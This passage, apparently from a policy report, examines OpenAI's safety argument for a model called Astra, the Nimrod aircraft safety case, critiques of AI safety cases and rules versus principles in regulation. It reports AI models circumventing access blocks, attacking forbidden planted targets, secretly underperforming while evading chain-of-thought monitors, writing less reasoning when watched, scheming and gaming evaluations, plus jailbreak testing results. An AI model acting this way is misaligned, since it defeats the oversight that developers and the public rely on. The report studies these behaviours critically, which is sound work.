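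| 2. Severe cyber harm could come from malicious users or from the model acting without authorisation. | Analysis of possible attacks | Partly: the framework distinguishes these two routes |
| 3. Ordinary users cannot obtain the most dangerous help. | Refusals, filters and action against suspicious accounts | No |
| 4. People who can obtain more of it are trustworthy. | Identity checks, account security and monitoring | No |
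| 5. Astra rarely exceeds its authority, and monitoring limits the damage when it does. | Alignment tests and live monitoring | No |
| 6. Attackers will not steal the model. | Encryption, access controls and isolation | Partly: the framework has a list of security practices for High models |
| 7. The safeguards therefore sufficiently minimise the risk. | The advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision | No |

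The framework suggests safeguards and ways to test them for the third, fourth and fifth steps, but only as illustrations and only for High models. For example, OpenAI had no written figure for how often a Critical model must refuse. The public summary also doesn't estimate how much risk remains, although the internal report is supposed to assess it.

The summary's argument concerns Astra's absolute risk and does not rely on other companies' models being dangerous too. Under the framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them, provided that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its own safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI did not use this exception to defend Astra.

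#### Malicious users

Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes the result more convincing. But a 91.5% refusal rate will not deter an attacker who can retry, so OpenAI added other safeguards. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful, and can pause the answer while another system checks it. OpenAI can also restrict or ban accounts.

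OpenAI's automated searches found new ways past these defences, and the company then added countermeasures. Four outside companies found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. These are decent results, but no amount of searching can show that no bypasses remain. OpenAI also recognises that an attacker could split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and spread them across several accounts.

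The access tiers have a large effect. The system card compares ordinary access with Daybreak Blue, the tier for vetted defenders:

| Task | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Testing a system by simulating an attacker | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Defenders do need these abilities, because a software company may not fix a flaw until someone shows that it matters. OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work to protect agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The figures also show how much depends on the fourth step, since anyone who takes over an approved account gets past much of the protection. This is presumably why OpenAI requires individual Daybreak Blue members to turn on stronger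 account security.

#### The model itself

OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's alignment to prevent unauthorised actions, and treats monitoring as a second layer. In one test, it gave models extremely difficult hacking puzzles and planted easier targets, which the models were not supposed to touch, in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked these targets in about 55% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. When a warning or access restriction blocked a workplace task, however, Astra looked for a way around the block 19% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

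Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the card to stress that finding no failures in such tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. The original results were encouraging, but the clarification would have been more useful on release day.

The monitoring system reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It also cannot automatically pause some requests sent through OpenAI's API, because those requests lack the identifiers that would link them into a single conversation.

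### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's own card contains the strongest evidence against release. Monitors often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra's chain of thought was less informative than its predecessor's, and Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote there.

OpenAI tested this by instructing models to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught almost every case with GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

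Hiding abilities can only make a model's rating too low, so it wouldn't undermine Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity. It would matter more for the lower ratings OpenAI gave Astra, High in biology and below High in self-improvement, because both assume that the model showed its full abilities in testing.

It also weakens the fifth step of the argument, much as awareness of tests weakened Anthropic's August argument about misalignment. The chain of thought is one of the few places that might show whether a model recognised a test. If it becomes less reliable, the alignment tests and the monitoring may fail together.

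OpenAI replies that most of the evasion occurred when researchers had told the model to evade, and that monitors did far better when they could also see its actions. In simulated sabotage of OpenAI's own systems, almost no attempts got past a sensitive monitor with access to everything Astra did. But OpenAI's real monitoring system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to page the security team. And in one test where researchers had ordered Astra to attack a planted target, merely telling it that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less, and the monitor missed more of the attacks.

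AISI examined the same problem before the release. It found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not have time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

In the card, OpenAI promises not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. Such a limit would be a useful codified standard, but OpenAI did not state it, and the next major model tested the promise within eleven weeks.

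### Has a pattern formed?

At the High level, OpenAI has largely been able to reuse existing safeguards. It first released a model that it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 22 September it released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that it also rated High, with the safeguards already described in the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI still tested both models, but it did not design new safeguards for them. Both also resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol had. Reusing safeguards in this way is close to how a railway company uses a reference system.

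The Critical level has less history. The next model with that rating was GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. OpenAI again restricted access to the most dangerous abilities, releasing the model to selected vetted customers in early November. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI also added cyber-specific monitoring and, by default, accepted programming requests only from approved networks.

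GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a model for everyday use at a quarter of the price. OpenAI rated both Critical in cybersecurity. The two releases of an Astra model compare as follows:

| | GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-6.2 Astra, November |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | High, a first for an external release |
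| First users | A limited set of vetted organisations | Paying users and developers on the same day |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Much better than its predecessor | Worse at first, so OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better than its predecessor | Better again in some tests |

Some parts of the process recur. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has sections on internal deployment, routes to harm and safeguards. It now also separates the tests that informed the Critical cyber rating from those included only for information.

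OpenAI did not repeat the staged release. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both models went on the first day to developers and to paying users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI may have had good reason for this, since it could have learned more from two and a half months of experience with the first Astra than it would from a few days with vetted organisations. But the published framework does not specify when a developer may skip that stage, so the next release could follow either precedent.

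The safeguards have not settled either. OpenAI described the safeguards for each Astra release as its strongest yet, which is probably good for safety but sets no minimum that a future model must meet. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi credits OpenAI with admitting the self-improvement rating and calls its extra monitoring and alignment checks "not nothing", but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most. He also thinks OpenAI has no plan to stop the decline in monitoring. If OpenAI has applied its limit to GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders have no figure to check the result against.

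Better evidence that the process can stop a release came on 18 November, when OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company's new stage-by-stage safety reviews apply to its frontier models in general, so they no longer depend on someone noticing that a particular model is exceptional.

So far, though, OpenAI both sets the requirements and judges whether it has met them. The Michael Dukakis Institute praises the company for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objects that OpenAI defined the "Critical" threshold on its own scale and assessed the model itself. The objection about self-assessment is now weaker, because AISI, an outside body, confirmed much of the ability behind the rating in its December tests. But OpenAI itself still judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

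## The Nimrod safety case and the doubts about AI safety cases

OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra and Anthropic's argument about misalignment both rely on the idea that people who write out their reasoning are more likely to notice mistakes in it, but people don't always notice them. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The year before, the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that was supposed to find dangers like this one.

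The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. Most guides to writing safety cases now refer to his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

### A danger in the design

The Nimrod had a duct that carried very hot air through a compartment where fuel could collect. The manufacturers had created the danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, connecting an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and adding permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989. After that, fuel could overflow from a tank during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage, seep in through the joints and reach the duct. Haddon-Cave thought this was the most likely cause of the fire, and a leaking fuel coupling the next most likely.

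If he was right, nothing on the aircraft had broken. *MASSC Issue 3*, the British military aviation regulator's manual on safety cases, emphasises that the valve and the duct both worked as designed. An engineer who checked each part against its specification would have found no fault, because the danger came from how the parts combined. Codified standards for individual parts are poor at catching this kind of hazard, which a good risk argument should be able to catch.

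### How the authors missed it

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote the first two parts of the safety case, and the ministry's Nimrod team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary of events. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, had both labels. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE's managers gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the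 reports carefully, and QinetiQ did so without reading any of them. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable".

The safety case also contained plain factual errors, which the regulator's manual lists:

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the compartment | The compartment had neither |
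| The hot duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it throughout the flight for air conditioning |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling will leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

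The first error was probably the most harmful, because anyone who did worry about a fire would have believed there was a second line of defence.

Aircrew or mechanics could have corrected most of these statements in an afternoon. But Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. In November 2004, while the work was still under way, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, but even then nobody looked at H73 properly.

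### Arguing for a settled conclusion

Haddon-Cave found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were documenting something they already knew. A reviewer of a safety case is supposed to start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

This assumption affects what people look for. An engineer who has to support the claim that the fire risk is acceptable will collect supporting evidence, such as drawings that show insulation, a low estimate for leaks and a long record of safe flights. To find the fault, the engineer would have had to ask how fuel could reach the duct, and the task did not require that. The tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes is called confirmation bias, and people acting in good faith can have it. The long safety record was also weaker evidence than it looked,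 because the fleet had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about half that time and had flown more intensively since the late 1990s.

The document's length then hid the gaps. Haddon-Cave complained that military safety cases gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and that consultants padded the documents to justify their invoices and add a "thud factor". A reader with several hundred pages to read will struggle to tell an unresolved hazard from a resolved one if each takes up a page. Diagrams can also hide gaps. Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which a main claim branches into smaller claims and finally into evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN charts yards long, and he warned that starting from the claim "this is safe" can lead people to fill in whatever supports it.

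OpenAI's checks on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o failed in a different way, because they included no test for the fault. The Nimrod safety case had listed the fatal hazard and given it a number, but nobody involved wanted to know how dangerous it was.

### Would a better safety case have worked?

Haddon-Cave concluded that careful authors would have found the danger and prevented the accident. He calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also concludes from the Nimrod that safety cases are crucial to safety, but only if used effectively.

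This defence warrants a little suspicion, since supporters of any method can blame its failures on bad execution, but in this case there is specific evidence for it. Earlier flights had shown that fuel could escape from the valve during refuelling and get back into the fuselage, and the crews knew that the duct stayed hot. To identify the danger, the people who wrote the safety case needed only to consult the maintenance records and talk to those who flew the aircraft.

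It is harder to explain why such failures recur. In 2001 Lord Cullen's inquiry into a fatal rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had already found that safety cases were bureaucratic, that companies relied too much on outside consultants to write them, and that auditors followed the paperwork without checking what happened in practice. The Nimrod team, which worked from that April until 2005, made all the same mistakes.

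Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the method but changing how the ministry used it:

- The armed forces and their regulator should write the safety cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.
- Each type of aircraft should have one concise document for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks.
- The document should be called a "risk case", as a reminder that its purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.
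- It should be succinct, proportionate, easy to understand and accessible to the people who need it.

He also endorsed a suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that authors should argue "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and identify where more work is needed.

According to DE&S, the ministry's equipment organisation, the review led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. The new name for safety cases did not last, and the authority's manual still uses the old term, though it has a chapter on how safety cases go wrong.

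AI developers already follow part of this advice by writing their own risk arguments. But Haddon-Cave also wanted aircrew involved because they had the greatest personal interest in getting the answer right. An AI company's staff know the model best, while most of the people exposed to the risk work outside the company.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research in *Safety Cases* (2021) and concluded that the evidence for the value of safety cases was weak. All three work at York, where researchers developed much of the method, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. The main study they found, which NASA published in 2017, relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. They called reports from large projects "little more than detailed anecdotes" and took seriously the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's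 2011 objection that safety cases encourage confirmation bias.

Safety cases may help even though the evidence that they do is weak. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson points out that major accidents are too rare for anyone to isolate the effect of safety cases from everything else that influences accidents. This is true, and it makes showing that safety cases don't work as hard as showing that they do. Wilkinson also thinks that mature systems such as Britain's have already dealt with most of Leveson's concerns. The Nimrod safety case is some evidence against this, since the ministry and its contractors completed it in Britain about four years after Cullen had described the same faults.

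Habli and colleagues think it is more useful to ask whether engineers would improve safety more by spending the money and effort on something else, such as following detailed standards written for their field. They outline a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case in GSN, a table of hazards showing that each risk is low, and the records required by DO-178C, the codified standard for such software. Researchers would first measure how well the engineers understood the ways their software could contribute to an accident, then count software-related safety events over five years.

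They hypothesise that a more rigorous argument would make very little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system, but would reduce the number of safety events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft along the taxiway by itself. They also suspect that too much rigour could be harmful, because formal mathematical notation makes it harder for people to discuss the argument and see what remains uncertain. These hypotheses are plausible and fit the practice of the offshore industry, which demands more analysis for less familiar activities. But the study is only a proposal, and they admit that it would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it.

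### The inability argument

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. That March, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument for developers to use: the AI cannot cause a catastrophe, outside measures would stop it, it would behave well even if it could do harm, or other AI systems that have earned people's trust assess it as safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues published their sketch for an imaginary chatbot in October, and in November another group published a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute also started a research programme on safety cases that year.

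Developers have mostly relied on the first of these arguments, inability. For cyberattacks, it goes roughly like this:

1. Experts work out how someone could use the model to cause severe harm.
2. For each route, they identify tasks that the model would have to perform.
3. Testers turn these tasks into evaluations and try hard to draw out the model's full ability.
4. The model fails, so it cannot provide the help that the attacker would need.

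This argument is attractive because it leaves the developer with less to prove. If an attack has five necessary steps and the model can't help with one of them, the developer doesn't have to show that the model is well behaved or that its filters work. The argument also holds if an attacker steals the model, as long as the attacker can't train the missing ability into it. OpenAI used this type of argument for gpt-oss.

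The weakness of arguing that a model lacks dangerous abilities is that this eventually becomes false. Anthropic could no longer rule out dangerous biological ability in Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity in 2026. For these models, the developers had to argue that their safeguards would hold. That is much harder, because a safeguard has to stop every serious attempt.

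As models improve, the evidence that they are incapable of harm also becomes less reliable before that conclusion becomes false. A failed test indicates inability only if the model was trying. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, and when OpenAI told Astra to do this secretly, a monitor reading its reasoning usually missed it. Weak models were probably not capable of such deception, so developers could treat their failures as evidence of inability. The inability argument is therefore strongest for weak models, which hardly need a safety argument.

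Testers have partial remedies. They can fine-tune a model to do its best on a task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or compare its results with those expected from its size and training. They can also set the threshold well below the dangerous level, though this does not help much if the model is deliberately underperforming.

### The criticism from safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published by Feakins and colleagues in March 2026, examines about a dozen documents on AI safety cases from companies and research groups. Most are sketches or templates, usually for a single danger. Researchers have not yet agreed on which notation to use or what a safety case's main claim should be.

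Feakins and colleagues begin with the reason AI researchers give for adopting safety cases, which is that other dangerous industries use them. That reason holds only if the researchers also adopt those industries' techniques. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have largely kept the name and left out much of the substance.

Their main complaint is that AI safety cases tend to come too late. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design and then tested the result. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because testers could not find anything seriously wrong. By then, developers can no longer change what went into the training data or choose a design whose reasoning is easier to monitor. The Nimrod safety case had much the same problem, because it was written for an aircraft that had already been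 flying for 30 years.

They also find faults in the arguments. In the template for cyberattacks, for example, no reasoning connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack. Definitions of harm are another problem, because some researchers count only catastrophes with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. This leaves it unclear when a known fault, such as a model learning the wrong goal, becomes a hazard that someone must manage.

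#### Their own example

Feakins and colleagues then draw up a safety argument in GSN. The main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this claim, the argument lists two events that the developer has to control: a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they ask what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards, and attach evidence from published research.

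Their example of weapons knowledge shows how this would work. A model learns about weapons from its training data, which are too extensive for the developer to remove everything on the subject. Training on human feedback makes the model refuse many dangerous requests, but not reliably, so the developer also trains it to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and a named person has to accept it or pay for more protection. That person may also have to accept side effects, such as the sycophancy that training on human feedback can cause.

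This improves on a list of test results because a reader can see what each measure is for and who is responsible for the remaining risk. But the example is much less convincing on deception. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Researchers measured those rates in tests. A deceptive model might behave better when it recognises a test, and a better diagram does not solve this problem. The example is also not about a particular model, so it cannot show how much evidence would be enough.

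A more general reply to the engineers is that nobody aboard a Nimrod was trying to defeat its safety case, whereas an AI developer has to allow for users who look for gaps in its safeguards, and perhaps for a model that does the same. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have traditionally kept safety and security cases apart, and they expect many quantitative methods to transfer poorly to AI. If the argument for following established practice is that it works, it is also weakened by a 2021 review, co-written by Habli, one of the three authors, which called the evidence for that practice weak.

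The advice to start early still holds despite these objections. OpenAI has moved toward this by adding reviews at each stage of a model's development and planning to write safety cases for training as well as for release.

### Can companies make a strong enough case in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has a more pessimistic objection. In early 2025 he estimated that if companies built AI within four years that outperformed the best human experts at practically all mental work, there was a less than 20% chance that they would manage to make "high-assurance" safety cases for it. Such a case would be a thorough, auditable argument that a company's AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, with a total risk over the company's lifetime of perhaps less than 0.25%.

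He gave four main reasons:

- *Theft.* The company would have to protect its model against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He doubted that any company could do this within four years, at least without crippling its own productivity.
- *Scheming.* The company would have to show that the model was not secretly working against it. Even if every kind of evidence looked favourable, which he thought unlikely, he might still put the chance of scheming at around 3%. Getting from there to 0.25% would require a further twelvefold reduction.
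- *Limited help from AI.* On optimistic assumptions, earlier AI systems might add the equivalent of six years of safety research. About five of those would come from systems powerful enough to need a strong safety case of their own, in part to show that they had not sabotaged the research.
- *Competition.* A company that could not make the case would probably carry on anyway, because a pause of several years would end its position at the frontier. Greenblatt thinks a relatively responsible company often should carry on, since it could use its models to reduce the danger from others.

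The figures for scheming are one person's judgements, and Greenblatt says they depend heavily on prior beliefs. The point about theft doesn't have this weakness, and Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky has made it too. The prediction about competition has held up well so far. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause about a year later, for much the same reason.

However, the estimate applies to a very demanding standard of proof, so it is little evidence about whether a company can make a good case that its filters will keep amateurs from building a biological weapon. Clymer thinks companies could already offer high assurance against some misuse of that kind, because they can pay skilled people to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours and see what gets through. No one can run an equivalent trial of an AI that might take over.

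Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports, which set out the evidence of danger and don't have to conclude that the model is safe. He worries that researchers who have to argue for safety will start to reason like advocates, as the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case did. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, so he is criticising bad safety cases. The two positions overlap. Haddon-Cave wanted "risk cases" for the same reason that Greenblatt wants risk reports, and Anthropic's Risk Reports use Greenblatt's preferred name but include a structured argument that the risk is low. The outside reviewers of those reports read the reasoning and disputed parts of it, a more thorough review than QinetiQ gave the Nimrod safety case.

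Renaming the safety case won't remove its bias if the same people write it under the same pressure. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed a stronger remedy, also called a "risk case", in which a second document argues that the system is too dangerous and reviewers read it alongside the developer's safety case. Someone whose job was to show that the Nimrod could catch fire would at least have had a reason to open the file on H73. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected risk cases, and that Haddon-Cave, who invented them, meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. But his risk case was a reformed safety case, while Clymer's would be an opposing argument, so the ministry's experience with the first is a poor guide to the second.

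Clymer still thinks safety cases are worth writing, mainly because writing them forces researchers to think clearly. For instance, a model might turn against people so rarely that no test would reveal it, yet often enough that it would happen once millions of copies were in use. The first copy to turn might then persuade the others. A developer who has to justify the step from tests to deployment is more likely to notice this risk than one who looks only at test results.

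Clymer is also more optimistic than Greenblatt about very powerful AI. Clymer thinks that with a couple of years of careful research, developers could become more than 90% confident that a superintelligent system was safe. They would start with a system they had good reason to trust on a limited range of tasks, have it help build and check a slightly stronger one, and then repeat the process. However, an early mistake would carry through the whole chain, and later systems might hide it too well for people to find. Even if the method worked, 90% confidence would fall far short of Greenblatt's 0.25%.

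Others who favour safety cases accept that nobody can yet write a convincing one for such a system, but see this as a reason to require them. If developers get used to making the case for today's models, a failure to make it for a much more dangerous one will be an obvious warning. This is a good argument when a regulator can refuse permission, but a weaker one when the policy is voluntary, because a company that has already decided to go ahead can lower its standard of proof until the case succeeds.

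## Moving from principles to rules as practice matures

A company that writes its own safety policy can lower its standard of proof, which is a reason for governments to write the requirements instead. But governments would then have to specify tests and safeguards that the developers themselves keep revising. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", closely supervise how developers apply them, and replace them with specific rules as understanding grows.

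A specific rule of this kind is a codified standard. A developer needs a risk argument to show that it has followed a broad principle. The proposal would therefore move decisions from risk arguments to codified standards, but only for the most capable general-purpose models.

### How rules and principles fail

Schuett and colleagues compare a speed limit of 70 miles an hour with a duty to "drive at a reasonable speed". A camera can enforce the limit, but someone has to judge in each case whether a speed was reasonable. Most requirements fall between these extremes, and one law can contain requirements at several levels of detail.

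Rules often cover the wrong cases. A speed limit, for example, forbids some safe driving on an empty road and permits dangerous driving in fog. Companies can also follow a rule's wording while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. An AI model that recognises when it is being evaluated could defeat a testing rule in much the same way, even if its developer never intended this.

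Principles leave more room for a company's appetite for risk than rules do. A cautious company may do more than it needs to, and a reckless one much less, while both believe they have complied. Regulators also have more discretion, which they may use arbitrarily. After an accident, it can be hard to say who was responsible, because nobody had told the company exactly what to do.

### Choosing the level of detail

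To decide how specific a requirement should be, Schuett and colleagues ask four questions:

- *How well do people understand the risk?* A specific rule is safer to write when experts can trace the chain of events that leads to harm and mostly agree about it.
- *Is it clear what would reduce the risk?* If competent companies would do quite different things, a rule may impose the wrong one on all of them.
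- *How much does legal certainty matter?* Companies can plan and invest more easily if they know in advance what will be enough.
- *Do the companies' interests match the public's?* If they do, companies can have more freedom to interpret the requirement.

For AI, Schuett and colleagues answer no to the last question, because developers have commercial reasons to underinvest in safety. One can argue that this favors rules, because such companies should not interpret principles for themselves, or that it favors principles, because they would look for gaps in any rule. Schuett and colleagues leave the choice between rules and principles open on this point and conclude only that somebody must watch developers closely.

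A legislature, a regulator or a standards body could write the detailed rules. The choice depends on who has the expertise, who can revise the rules quickly and whose interests are closest to the public's. Legislatures are usually the slowest. Standards bodies can also be slow if they need consensus, and industry may dominate them.

For now, Schuett and colleagues would keep most requirements abstract at all three levels. They suggest developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new system, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Outsiders would test the models and audit the developers, and governments would urgently hire people who can judge the results.

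The plan assumes that regulators can assess a company's practices more easily than they can design better ones. That is usually true, but assessment requires good access and enough staff. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to question the company's conclusions about automated research, and the EU's AI Office began enforcement with 36 people in its evaluation unit. Without real supervision, a principle constrains developers about as much as a voluntary policy does.

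Experience does not always lead to more rules. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, partly because the requirements had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island and partly because they were burdensome. Anthropic has also moved from lists to arguments. Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators at first knew more about the technology than the industry did, because the US military had developed it, whereas AI regulators start with less knowledge than the companies.

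### What a rule costs

The economic reasoning behind such choices draws heavily on the work of the legal scholar Louis Kaplow. His terms can confuse readers here because he uses "standard" to mean an open-ended norm, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", whose content a court decides after the event. His "rule" is close to what this report calls a codified standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that a rule usually costs more to create, while an open-ended norm costs more each time someone interprets or applies it. People are also more likely to comply with the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A small developer might be able to follow a checklist but not afford the experts needed to work out what "acceptable risk" means for its model.

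Kaplow defines a rule by whether its content was settled before people acted, regardless of how detailed it is. A risk argument only partly fits this definition, because the developer works it out before the release but only for that decision.

The trade-off can be written as an inequality. It is worth codifying a practice if

F < N × (s − e)

where:

- F is the extra cost of writing the rule, compared with writing an open-ended requirement;
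- N is the number of decisions the rule will cover before it goes out of date;
- s is the saving per decision, meaning the cost of a risk argument minus the cost of checking compliance with the rule;
- e is the extra harm expected per decision because the rule makes more or worse mistakes than a risk argument would.

Here are invented figures for routine updates and for releases of models with dangerous abilities, counting all developers together and assuming that a rule lasts two years:

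| | Routine updates | Dangerous releases |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of writing the rule (F) | $3 million | $20 million |
| Decisions in two years (N) | 400 | 8 |
| Cost of one risk argument | $60,000 | $5 million |
| Cost of one compliance check | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Saving per decision (s) | $50,000 | $4 million |
| Extra expected harm per decision (e) | $10,000 | $10 million |
| N × (s − e) | $16 million | −$48 million |

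For updates, the extra harm is an added 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 million fault, and the rule is clearly worth writing. For dangerous releases, the extra harm is an added 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster.

The second rule fails because its mistakes do more harm, not because there are few dangerous releases. If both approaches made equally costly mistakes, the rule would save $32 million over eight releases and cost only $20 million to write. But once the extra harm per release exceeds the saving, each further release under the rule adds to the loss. The rule would be worth writing only if it raised the chance of disaster by less than about 1 in 67,000 per release. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so for severe risks we can use the inequality to see what the decision depends on, but not to make the decision.

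Codifying checks can also reduce harm, because risk arguments contain mistakes that a simple check would catch. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft listed a fire suppression system in a compartment that had none. Anthropic rated its biological risk "very low" while its classifiers were switched off for thousands of contractors. It would make sense to codify some checks even for the most dangerous models, such as confirming that the safeguards in the argument are running.

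#### When the rule goes out of date

The two-year life is a generous assumption in AI. With the same figures for routine updates, a shorter life changes the result quickly:

| Life of the rule | Updates covered | Net saving on those updates | After paying $3 million to write the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 400 | $16 million | $13 million gain |
| 1 year | 200 | $8 million | $5 million gain |
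| 6 months | 100 | $4 million | $1 million gain |
| 3 months | 50 | $2 million | $1 million loss |

After 75 updates, or four and a half months, the rule has saved as much work as it took to create. If its tests become useless sooner, developers would do better to write a short argument for each update.

A rule can still be worth adopting when its tests stop working, if they are cheap to replace. Suppose replacing them costs $1 million a quarter. The rule then recovers its costs within six months and gains $1 million every quarter after that. This is a good reason to leave the details to a body that can change them quickly rather than write them into legislation.

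The worst outcome is an outdated rule that stays in force. If new models learn to pass the old tests and the extra harm rises to $80,000 per update, the rule causes a net loss of $30,000 each time, or $6 million a year. Companies might not notice, because their compliance costs would stay low.

### What has to exist first

People have to agree on how to measure the result of a practice before they can codify it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines the framework for federal regulation that OpenAI proposed in June. It finds that OpenAI specified its plan to override state laws much more fully than the measurement methods, the threshold definitions or the institutions that would assess companies. Most of what the system would need did not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

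Several organisations also need to have used the practice repeatedly, or nobody can tell whether it works outside the company that invented it. OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss doesn't meet this condition, since few other developers have visibly tried the method. Finally, the people writing the rule need to know how things go wrong. Aviation's guidelines grew out of accident investigations, and AI has a much shorter history of accidents to learn from.

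A sycophancy test for chatbot updates comes fairly close to meeting all these conditions. Sycophancy is a well-known fault, at least two large developers have measured it, and updates are frequent enough to justify the work. The developers would still have to agree on which conversations to test and how much flattery is too much.

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in AI risk management into three types, which is useful here because the types call for different responses:

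| Type of problem | What a rule could do |
|---|---|
| Experts have not reached a scientific or technical consensus | Very little, since it would have to pick a side before the evidence is in |
| AI practice conflicts with established risk management | Settle the conflict, but only after someone has decided which side should give way |
| Experts agree on what to do, but companies do it badly or not at all | Make them do it |

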